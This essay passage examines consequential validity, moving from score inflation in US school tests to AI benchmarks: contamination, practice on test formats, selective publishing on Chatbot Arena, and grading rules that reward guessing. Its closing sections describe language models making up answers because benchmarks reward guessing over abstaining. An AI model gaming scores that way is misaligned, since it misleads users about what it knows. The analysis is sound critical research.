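In a well-known case, scores on Texas's state test had risen dramatically, and Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the rise with NAEP results in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Texas fourth-graders had improved more in mathematics on NAEP than pupils nationwide, but less than they had on the state test. So the Texas gains could be partly real and partly inflated.

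Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that we should expect pupils to improve faster on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a good objection if the state claims only that pupils have learned its curriculum. But if an official says Texas children have become better at mathematics, the improvement should carry over to other reasonable mathematics tests.

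In *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) accept that even real gains will carry over only partly, and conclude that the simple comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. They describe a more sensitive but harder method: finding out which aspects of performance improved most and comparing them with what people infer from the scores. Suppose a state test always asks about area with a picture of a rectangle. If pupils improve on those questions but not on questions about the area of a floor described in words, they have probably learned the format. If they improve on both, and NAEP has few questions about area, the gap between the tests is harmless.

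In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far, using results from 2009 to 2024 for grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC. In more than a third of cases, a state's scores were not comparable from one NAEP year to the next because the state had changed its test or its pass marks. They also left the period from 2019 to 2022 out of their model because of the pandemic. About 630 two-year trends remained.

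An overlooked change to a test could look like score inflation, so the researchers rechecked the records of every case in which the state test and NAEP disagreed sharply, along with some in which the two nearly agreed, without knowing which were which. They found overlooked changes only among the sharp disagreements.

Over two years, gains on the state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If the gap grew at that rate for ten years, a state with no improvement on NAEP would appear to have raised its middle pupil to about the 60th percentile. Earlier studies that reardon and colleagues cite found a larger average gap of 0.08, both in 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and in four states in the 1990s.

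An average over hundreds of trends is much more reliable than the figure for one state. NAEP tests so few pupils that only about half of the variation in its two-year state trends reflects real differences, and only 38% since 2015. A single state's gap may therefore be mostly noise. The state tests are biased upward but more precise, and the researchers found that a statistically adjusted state trend could sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own results did.

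The study can't show why the gap exists. It lists teaching to the test and cheating as possible causes, but also innocent differences in what the tests cover. Theories of score inflation predict the largest gaps in the first years of a new test, while teachers are learning what is on it. But schools that have just adopted a new curriculum would also improve fastest at first, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

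Surveys of teachers provide limited evidence about a test's effects. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey about Kentucky's state test. Teachers said they had both changed their teaching broadly and prepared students specifically for the test. They attributed their schools' early gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. These are opinions, but teachers have no obvious motive to play down their own schools' results.

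Researchers also disagree about whether high stakes cause score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that inflation comes from lax test security, whatever the stakes, and that studies blaming the stakes left out an important variable. If so, states should guard their questions better and could leave the penalties alone. Better security would stop teachers from rehearsing the actual questions, but it would do much less to prevent inflation on a test whose questions are secret but follow the same pattern every year.

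### Pupils near the pass mark

A school test can have bad effects even if every score is accurate. No Child Left Behind judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set standard, so a school gained nothing when a very weak pupil improved but still failed. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) studied the law's effects in Chicago using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much the results of different groups changed when a policy took effect.

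The weakest pupils did not score higher in reading or mathematics after the city introduced accountability, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The researchers studied fifth-graders under the federal law and sixth-graders after a similar reform in 1996. They concluded that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers devote to pupils of different abilities. Test scores don't directly measure how teachers spent their time, but a press account quoted in Neal and Schanzenbach's (2012) slides on the study supports this conclusion. It describes teachers being told to cross off the pupils who would never pass and those who would pass anyway, which left the ones in between.

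Suppose 50 of a school's 100 pupils would normally pass a test. If teachers give all their extra help to ten pupils just below the pass mark and all ten pass, the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, though the other 90 have learned no more than usual. Comparing the results with a second test might not reveal a problem, because the ten really did improve.

Under Messick's limiting rule, the harm to the neglected pupils does not count against the validity of the pupils' own scores. The test measured the pupils correctly, and the harm comes from the policy. The state could give schools credit for every pupil's progress without changing the questions. But the state also treats the pass rate as a measure of how well the school teaches. As a measure of teaching, the pass rate suffers from construct underrepresentation because it leaves out progress far above or below the pass mark. So the same harm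 can count against the policy or against a measurement, depending on which score the investigator examines.

Welner thinks that policies like this one change what matters most about a test. When officials use a test mainly to influence teaching, they need to validate the policy as well as the scores. He imagines one test that measures poorly but requires complex, applied work, and another that measures well but covers only superficial learning. A policy maker might reasonably prefer the first, because teachers who prepare pupils for it will teach something worthwhile. That preference makes sense if the only aim is better lessons. But Welner also complains that judging teachers by their pupils' scores must feel arbitrary to them, and a less accurate test would make that worse.

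### Why testers seldom look

Cizek and colleagues looked for evidence of consequences and found it for 2 of 283 published tests and in none of 1,007 articles on validity from 1999 to 2008. Years later, the editorial *On Consequential Validity* still described research on the effects of testing as unexpectedly scarce.

Cizek's explanation is that consequences are not evidence of validity, so people who validate tests have no reason to study them. But the edition of the *Standards* in force for most of that decade counted consequences as evidence of validity. Testers may have ignored it because they agreed with Cizek or because they found the work too expensive.

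A test's effects are hard to study partly because they may take years to appear, whereas a publisher can check the test's questions and its agreement with other tests before selling it. The Center for Assessment notes that even organizations that do evaluate their tests often have to spread the cost over a long period, so they rarely have all the evidence at once. By the time they have it, the program is already running, and they can seldom abandon it.

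Another part of the problem, according to the Center, is that users and developers each say the work is the other's responsibility, and the federal review of state tests distracts states from more meaningful studies. The cause, according to the editorial, is how psychologists define a test. A developer can ignore managers who misunderstand the results if "the test" is only the questions and the scoring, but those mistakes become the developer's problem too if the test includes the score report and the training of the people who read it. The broader definition might change what developers feel responsible for, but it wouldn't fund the follow-up.

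The Center's main complaint about validity theory is that neither the *Standards* nor most leading theorists explain how to weigh the evidence and reach an overall judgment. It recommends a "validity scorecard", used by one testing organization, which summarizes the evidence so far and how well it supports each intended use.

Cizek's counts also leave out some of the best work. Neal and Schanzenbach wrote their study for an economics journal, and the Kentucky survey came from RAND, a policy research organization. This partly supports Cizek, who wants testers to borrow program evaluation methods for questions about use. It also suggests that outsiders do this work when they have the data and an interest in the policy. State school tests affect millions of children, and NAEP provides an independent check on them. A company that sells a hiring test to thousands of employers usually has neither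 advantage, because each employer sees only its own results and seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

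## How AI researchers have taken up the idea

Validity theory reached AI research partly through work on fairness. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach listed consequential validity among seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement works. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, published the same year, Jacobs argued that validity has to include consequences because the way people measure a quality changes how they understand it. For instance, once banks measure creditworthiness with a particular score, people may start to think that being creditworthy means having a high score.

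Messick's reason was slightly different, since he thought that a test's effects could reveal its faults. If Jacobs is right, the effects can also hide those faults, because once people have changed their idea of the construct to fit the test, the test will seem to match it.

Other AI researchers who drew on Messick kept less of the idea. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists all six of his aspects of construct validity, but describes the one about consequences only in terms of bias, fairness and distributive justice. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which examines the automatic scores researchers use to grade computer-generated text, builds on Messick's theory but uses only two kinds of validity, construct validity and agreement with a measure people already trust.

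In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) returned to the list of seven, which they call "lenses", and described consequential validity as the broadest. The other six concern whether a measurement looks reasonable, covers the concept, agrees with similar measures, differs from measures of other things, predicts related events and confirms what people already know about the concept.

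### Counting demeaning text

Their main example is an attempt to measure how much demeaning text about social groups an AI system produces. They adapt a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates defining a concept from building a tool to measure it.

People understand "demeaning text" in different ways. To define it, the researchers first choose which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then choose which linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They recruit annotators and write instructions for them only after making these choices. A text's score is the total number of times the patterns occur, so a reply that compares a group to an animal twice and to a disease once scores 3.

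Writing the definition first lets people outside computer science argue with it. Someone with a disability might point out that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". That omission would be much harder to notice in software.

Nearly every step has effects of its own. Choosing three groups makes all the others a lower priority, so a company that trains its chatbot to reduce this score has less reason to worry about insults to immigrants. Members of the chosen groups may feel excluded if nobody consulted them about the definition, even if someone asks for their opinion later. Annotators may burn out, or suffer from reading abusive text for low pay. If the company uses the score to block text, it may block replies it would want to allow, such as advice to a disabled person writing about their own life.

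Wallach and colleagues treat all of this as evidence about validity, though they note that its focus is very different from that of the other lenses. Messick's limiting rule, which counts harm against a test only if it comes from a fault in the test, would exclude much of it. Underpaying annotators is wrong, but it doesn't show that their counts are inaccurate. It would become relevant if tired annotators started to miss insults.

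The blocked advice is a better candidate. If the score counts a writer's description of an insult as an insult, it reflects something other than demeaning text, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Whether the choice of groups is a flaw depends on how the score is interpreted. Leaving out immigrants is not a flaw if the score is presented as covering only three groups, but it is construct underrepresentation if a company presents the score as a measure of demeaning text in general.

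### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from what people say about a score. They use five kinds of validity:

- **Content:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion:** scores agree with a trusted standard or predict later results.
- **Construct:** the test measures the quality it is meant to measure.
- **External:** results hold in other settings.
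- **Consequential:** the evaluation takes account of the real-world effects of interpreting and using the scores.

How much each kind of validity matters depends on what is being claimed about a model. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Claiming only that it will solve other Olympiad problems mostly requires content and external validity. Claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook requires criterion validity, which researchers could check by giving it the textbook questions. Claiming that it reasons like an expert mathematician requires all five kinds, especially construct validity, because nobody can observe reasoning directly.

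This approach suits people who have to interpret benchmarks they didn't make. A journalist, for example, can't redesign the Olympiad but can work out which claims its results support. Salaudeen and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including the one from Wallach's team, focus on measuring a chosen concept well, which may lead people to discard an imperfect test that could still support a modest claim.

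The AI researchers describe their view as closest to that of Lissitz and Samuelsen. This is surprising, because Lissitz and Samuelsen wanted to study a test's impact under a name other than "validity". The AI researchers mainly follow them in refusing to put everything under construct validity.

Their most detailed example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It has 448 questions, and experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. The team made a "report card" that rates three claims about high-scoring models on each of the five kinds of validity. The three possible marks mean that the evidence is reasonable, that readers should be cautious, or that the evidence is insufficient. (A later review of research on losing control of AI, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from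 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates studies with the same three marks.)

The marks are the team's own subjective judgments. A policy brief by the same researchers, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), explains them in words:

| Claim about a high-scoring model | Support from GPQA | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Clear guidance on what the scores mean |
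| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences | More evidence needed | Open-ended questions, and fields such as medicine and engineering |
| It has general reasoning abilities | Largely unsupported | Other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and comparison with other reasoning tests |

These verdicts seem sensible, but the two documents differ on the evidence for the most modest claim. The brief says GPQA results have been shown to generalize to other graduate-level exams. The longer paper says this is unverified because comparisons with other multiple-choice science tests are lacking. If the paper is right, a high score is good evidence of performance on questions like GPQA's but weaker evidence of performance on other science exams.

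The paper's discussion of consequences covers whether decisions based on GPQA turn out as intended. If GPQA measures scientific reasoning, people could use high-scoring models to help with research or teaching. But if an employer mistakes skill at multiple-choice questions for general reasoning, it might replace its staff with a model that can't do their work. The researchers recommend clear guidance that separates a model's proven abilities from speculation.

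All of this is prediction, because the team kept the example short by using only evidence from the paper that introduced GPQA, which couldn't report what people later did with the scores. The report card has a column for consequences, but no one had collected any data to put in it. The brief reports that some developers already cite GPQA as proof of "scientific reasoning". The proposed remedy, guidance, is also untested, and it's not obvious that it would stop a company from making a claim that helps sell its product.

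### One term, several meanings

For Wallach's team, consequential validity is about the effects of measuring, including effects on the people who do the work. Salaudeen's team uses the term more loosely. In *Measurement to Meaning*, it refers in one place to whether deploying a model leads to good outcomes, and in another to whether emphasizing Olympiad problems makes researchers neglect other kinds of reasoning. In the policy brief, they say consequential validity is at risk when results systematically disadvantage certain groups, which sounds more like bias in the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting test results, groups consequential validity with external validity, as part of the link between test performance and real-world use.

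The effects of deploying a model are not necessarily effects of testing it. A hospital might install a model to help with diagnosis and find that its patients do worse. If the hospital chose the model because it came free with other software, no benchmark contributed to the harm. If the hospital relied on a benchmark score, Messick's rule applies. The harm counts against the score if the benchmark used tidy textbook cases and the model failed on doctors' hurried notes, but not if the model's diagnoses were as good as the score suggested and the staff ignored them.

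Bias in scores fits Messick's rule much better, since it is a fault in the test. A biased school exam harms some pupils by giving them lower marks than they deserve, whereas a biased benchmark usually harms people who use the model or people whom others use it on. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men and about Western places. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still answer questions about Nigeria badly. If people read the score as a measure of knowledge about the world, the benchmark's narrow coverage is construct underrepresentation, and the bad answers that Nigerian users get count against the benchmark.

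Researchers can find this kind of bias by reading the questions, before the model has harmed anyone, because the evidence they need is about the test's content rather than its consequences. They need a hospital's records to learn how a model affected its patients, and they have to ask annotators to learn whether they burned out. A developer who reports having "considered consequential validity" could have done only one of these things.

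### What a review of 445 benchmarks left out

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, is the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found so many contested or missing definitions. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly for 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 papers that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

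About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of the others a reader can't tell a real difference between two models from luck. At least 27% included some questions because they were easy to obtain. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so they reveal little about how well a model does harder arithmetic.

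Some of the review's figures are less reliable than they look. It reports that 78% of papers defined what they were measuring, but two experts who independently read the same sample of papers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper contained such a definition. Tossing coins would have produced about 50% agreement. The experts agreed more often on more factual questions, such as whether a paper compared models with humans (80%). The low agreement on definitions casts doubt on the 78% figure, but it doesn't suggest that the definitions were clear.

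The reviewers worked from a detailed list of questions, but none concerned the effects of a benchmark or the decisions its scores were meant to serve. The closest question was whether a paper compared its results with a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on a medical exam with how well a model helps doctors in practice. The reviewers found 23 papers that did, and judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already. Such a comparison can show that a score predicts useful work, but not what happens once hospitals start to buy models because of the score.

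The omission is odd because the review's introduction warns that poor benchmarks can misdirect research and policy, and cites Messick's 1998 paper on consequences. It also leaves the review without an equivalent of Cizek's count for published tests of people. Some of the 445 papers may discuss the effects of their benchmarks, but the reviewers didn't count how many do.

Later work has also concentrated on other kinds of evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks by checking whether tests of the same concept agree and tests of different concepts don't. One likely reason is that this evidence is easier to gather. Researchers can make such comparisons with a table of scores, but to study consequences they have to find out who used a score and what happened next.

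### Who gains power from benchmarks

*The Benchmark Trap*, by the philosopher Jason Branford and the computer scientist Angelie Kraft, is about consequences that a study of any single benchmark would probably miss. They argue that benchmarks shift power towards large AI companies. They rely on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who thought that ordinary social arrangements could oppress people even if nobody meant them to, and they find four of her five "faces of oppression" in AI benchmarking.

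Young's "exploitation" means that some people do the work and others collect the benefits. Researchers everywhere try to raise the same scores, but few besides the large companies can turn the improvements into products. "Marginalization" affects researchers who can't afford enough computing power to compete, and those whose work earns little recognition on the main benchmarks, such as work on less widely used languages. "Powerlessness" applies to users who have to trust scores they can't check or contest, and to researchers who compete under rules they didn't set. "Cultural imperialism" means that one group's standards are treated as neutral. The paper's example is Perspective API, a toxic-language detector that many researchers adopted as the standard despite its biases.

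Branford and Kraft think that most people in the field mean well. They call the injustice "avoidable" because the companies that could change the system don't. As a warning sign, they point to FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded and the research group Epoch AI created. The two organizations kept their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and advertised the model's result on the benchmark. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems.

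It is harder to show that benchmarks caused the inequality. Large companies would have more money and computing power whatever tests the field used. Messick's comparison with having no test at all might even favor benchmarks, because without public tests an unknown laboratory would have more trouble proving that its model was as good as a famous company's. Branford and Kraft consider the objection that anyone can use a benchmark, and reply that only rich institutions can fully exploit the gains. Their reply may be true, but it is mostly an argument against the concentration of the AI industry.

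Their case is stronger on the direction of research. If the best-known benchmarks are mostly in English, a developer gains little prestige by improving its model's Swahili, and Swahili data costs money to collect. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Companies don't write most benchmarks either. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean and colleagues, 230 papers had only academic authors, 186 had authors from both universities and industry, and 33 had only industry authors. However, the review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release by themselves, and a few famous benchmarks can matter more than hundreds of obscure ones. Branford and Kraft cite research that found that well-funded institutions increasingly create the most popular benchmarks.

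Shared benchmarks also have benefits. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too, and that common tests have given universities and companies a shared measure of progress.

Under Messick's rule, a small laboratory's loss of influence would not usually count against a benchmark, though that depends on what people take the ranking to mean. Computing power makes models better, so it is not a source of error in a ranking of models. But if people treat the ranking as a measure of who has the best research ideas, computing power becomes construct-irrelevant variance, and a clever team with little money can legitimately complain about its score.

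Branford and Kraft want regulators to set up repeated, local evaluations for particular uses and to give the people affected a say in them. A clinic in Kenya would learn more from a test with its own patients' questions than from a general medical benchmark. But results from hundreds of local tests would be hard to compare. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, so the practical issue is how many local tests to add and who should pay for them.

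### How far the comparison with schools goes

Most of the theory that AI researchers have borrowed comes from testing people, often in schools. The comparison works best if the developer corresponds to the school and the model to the pupil. Customers judge AI companies partly by their models' scores, much as the US government judged schools by their pupils' scores under No Child Left Behind. In both cases the organization doing the teaching has a reason to teach what is on the test.

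But a developer, unlike a school, owns and sells what it tests. It can train several versions of a model, release the one with the best scores and discard the rest. It can also run experiments that Neal and Schanzenbach couldn't run on Chicago's pupils, such as training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained for a benchmark, and then testing both on other tasks.

The developer trains the model, often runs the test, chooses which results to publish and earns money if they are good. When xAI used MASK to decide whether to release Grok, the duty that the 2014 *Standards* give to test users would have fallen on the company that wanted to sell the model. School districts also have to investigate their own decisions, but they usually have less to gain from a favorable finding. Branford and Kraft describe AI evaluation as a closed cycle in which the people who decide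 how to test systems also build them and profit from them. Outsiders wrote MASK, so the cycle is not completely closed, but xAI set its own release limit.

Most people affected by a benchmark never take it. A researcher who wants to know what an exam did to pupils can start with the list of pupils who sat it, but there is no such list of the patients, job applicants and customers affected by a decision to use a high-scoring model. Many of them won't know that an organization used a model in their case, let alone which benchmark led it to choose that model. The companies that sell and use the model may have some of the necessary records, but outside researchers usually don't.

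Scores also mean something different when the test taker isn't human. A person who can solve Olympiad problems can almost certainly do long multiplication, but someone has to check whether a model can. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. Psychologists have spent decades working out how human abilities relate to each other, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI researchers have no comparable account of models' abilities.

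Messick's limiting rule is harder to apply to AI benchmarks than to school tests. To blame a harm on something that a benchmark left out, an investigator has to know what the benchmark should have included. Teachers broadly agree on what reading involves, but AI researchers don't agree on what "reasoning" or "safety" involves in a model. So they may be able to show that relying on a score turned out badly, but not whether the benchmark or the decision to rely on it was at fault.

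## How benchmark use changes what models are trained to do

Benchmarks also affect the models themselves, and these effects are easier to study than those on patients or job applicants. Once a benchmark becomes well known, customers and journalists start to compare models by it. Developers then use it when building a model, keeping the training text, practice tasks and model versions that produce the best scores. Scores rise, and customers go on interpreting them as they did when nobody trained for the test, although part of each score now comes from the effort to raise it.

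Benchmark use can change what models are trained to do even if nobody cheats. Developers make thousands of choices about a model, and benchmarks let them compare the options quickly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) argues that developers in effect optimize scores at every stage, through their choice of data, model designs and algorithms.

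The result can be score inflation, as in schools. In AI it has several causes, which need different remedies. Writing new questions, for instance, helps if a model has memorized the old ones, but not if it was trained on their format.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. It often happens by accident, because developers collect text from much of the web, where people discuss benchmark questions. Developers can delete exact copies, but Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that paraphrases, partial solutions and text written by other models may remain and still point to the answer.

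They define the resulting error as a subtraction:

inflation = (score on the benchmark) − (score the model would get without contamination)

Nobody can observe the second number directly, so Song and colleagues looked for signs of contamination using 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed each question as completely as it could to a second copy, which answered it. In the other condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only these damaged versions. If a model works out its answers, the damage should lower its score or at best make no difference. Yet several models scored higher with the damaged questions, some by much more than others. The researchers think the fragments triggered memories of the original questions.

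Other explanations are possible. Several damaged versions of a question may together preserve something that a single careful version left out, though Song and colleagues argue that this effect should be small. The model copies that reword a question can also solve it, so their rewording may give away part of the answer. With only 100 questions, a gain of a few points could be luck. The audit is a reasonable way to find suspicious scores, but a customer can't use it to work out how many points to take off.

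Questions can repeat even on a test that gets new ones every day. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type any request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to models from the AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% of the requests were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of those from December were repeated word for word in January. A developer that trains on one month's requests has seen part of the next month's test. Most of the test is still new, however, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain a large lead.

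### Practice on the format

A model can get better at a test by practicing on similar questions, without seeing any from the test itself. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA. If both measure mathematical skill, the rankings should be similar, but they differed considerably when the models were tested directly. The researchers then gave every model the same preparation for each task using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for some of them. After this training, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

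The most likely reason is that some models had already had more practice than others on each type of question. If people read the scores as mathematical ability, these differences in practice create construct-irrelevant variance. Giving all models equal preparation removes much of this variance and requires no separate training data. However, the rankings could agree because both benchmarks measure some narrower skill, such as solving short textbook problems. A customer who plans to use a model as released may also care more about how well it does without preparation.

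Singh and colleagues tested the effect of practice directly. They gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of further training, varying only how much of the training material came from Chatbot Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, where another AI model compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

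| Arena material in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may not reflect general progress.

MMLU is used here as a check, as the national assessment is for state school tests, but it is a poor match. Practice at answering the public's requests has little to do with knowing law or chemistry, so we would expect the flat MMLU score even if the model had become much better at conversation. A fairer check would use another test of conversation, with different people asking the questions and judging the answers.

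LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, makes a different objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that a gain on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and a fixed list of requests, doesn't show an equal gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with the site's own rankings. But that correlation was measured on a particular set of models, and it may not hold for a model that has since trained on Arena material.

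### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

If model A's strength is 3 and model B's is 1, A should win 75% of the time. The site estimates the strengths from a limited number of votes, so every score includes some luck. A developer that enters one version of a model is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If it enters many and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average.

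Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected random matches on the site between January and March 2025 to see which developers were testing model versions anonymously. They found 27 versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from universities.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues found a large one in a simulation, but their paper reports it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. In its own simulation, the advantage was around 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its matches, and one with an 11-point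 lead wins about 52%.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, distinguishes choosing a version that got lucky from choosing one that is really better. It argues that a benchmark is supposed to help with choosing the better version, and that luck matters less as new people vote on the published model. That seems right, because if a model keeps its score after thousands of new votes, the site's users do like its answers. LMArena also promised that if a developer tested more than ten models at once, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

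Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As LMArena points out, this difference is ordinary noise, because both scores have a margin of error of around 20 points, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

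Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared there less often than its rivals. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to treat their estimates of the advantage with caution, but matter less for the finding that private testing took place, which LMArena doesn't deny. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

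More votes can correct for luck, but customers still can't tell from them what the developer was selecting for. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the version that people could download. The original score may have been a good measure of how much voters liked the customized model, but it was a poor guide to the version customers could get.

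Willison was disappointed that LMArena's reply to the study by Singh and colleagues did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then see how many versions a developer tried before getting a top score.

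### What popular benchmarks leave out

A developer can avoid contamination, report every result and still train a narrower model because of the benchmarks it uses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, shows how this happens in pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text.

Its method selects text that resembles benchmark questions. The researchers used a language model to represent questions from the benchmarks' training sets and a sample of 10 million web documents as points in space, with similar texts close together. For each question, they ranked the documents by closeness, and they scored each document by its best rank. They then trained a simple program to recognize high-scoring documents and used it to filter the whole collection. They removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so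 memorizing answers is an unlikely explanation for what they found.

Researchers trained more than 500 models. When they selected training text to match ten standard benchmarks, the models needed less than half the computing power to score as well on those benchmarks as models trained on text from a strong existing filter. But the researchers report that this selection weakened the models' broader capabilities. When they selected text to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as those trained with the existing filter.

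Perhaps few developers use this exact method, but the researchers point out that ordinary filters have similar effects. The makers of the existing filter tried various examples of "good" text and kept the ones that led to high benchmark scores. A developer may think it is choosing text for quality when it is choosing text that helps a model answer multiple-choice science questions.

Unlike with the other kinds of inflation, the score here may be accurate, because the model really is better at what the ten benchmarks test. The score becomes misleading when people treat the average of the ten as a measure of general ability, because the average doesn't show what the model lost. The problem may shrink as models grow. Small models in the study did best when trained on the top 3% of the text, but the estimated best share was about 30% for models trained with a thousand times as much computing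 power.

Benchmarks can also change which problems researchers choose to study. This effect is harder to measure because nobody can rerun a field's history without its benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the American defense research agency. This result helped cause a long decline in funding for AI. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and many researchers turned to neural networks.

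Both benchmarks narrowed research, which seems reasonable in hindsight because they directed it towards methods that worked. The danger is greater for subjects that no popular benchmark covers, as with Swahili. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Why grading rewards guessing

A scoring rule can also affect how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making up facts partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers this way.

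Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on the others, it scores 600. If it guesses, it gets about 100 more right and scores about 700. Guessing makes the model look better, although it can't reliably answer any more questions and now gives about 300 wrong answers.

If the benchmark subtracts one point for each error, the guesses add 100 points and lose 300. The guessing model's score falls to 400, while the model that abstains still gets 600.

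The general rule follows from the expected score for a single answer. Suppose an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1, and the model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 means a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. In the example, a penalty of one third would make guessing pointless, because the model would gain 100 points and lose 100.

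Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to state the confidence threshold for answering. The right threshold depends on the use. A quiz player may want an answer that is 30% likely to be right, but someone asking how many people an elevator can carry does not. The researchers also want the popular benchmarks to change their own grading, because a separate test for made-up facts would have little influence while all the others reward guessing.

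OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy. If one point were deducted for each error, the newer model would rank first, with −4 points per 100 questions against −51, but a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both.

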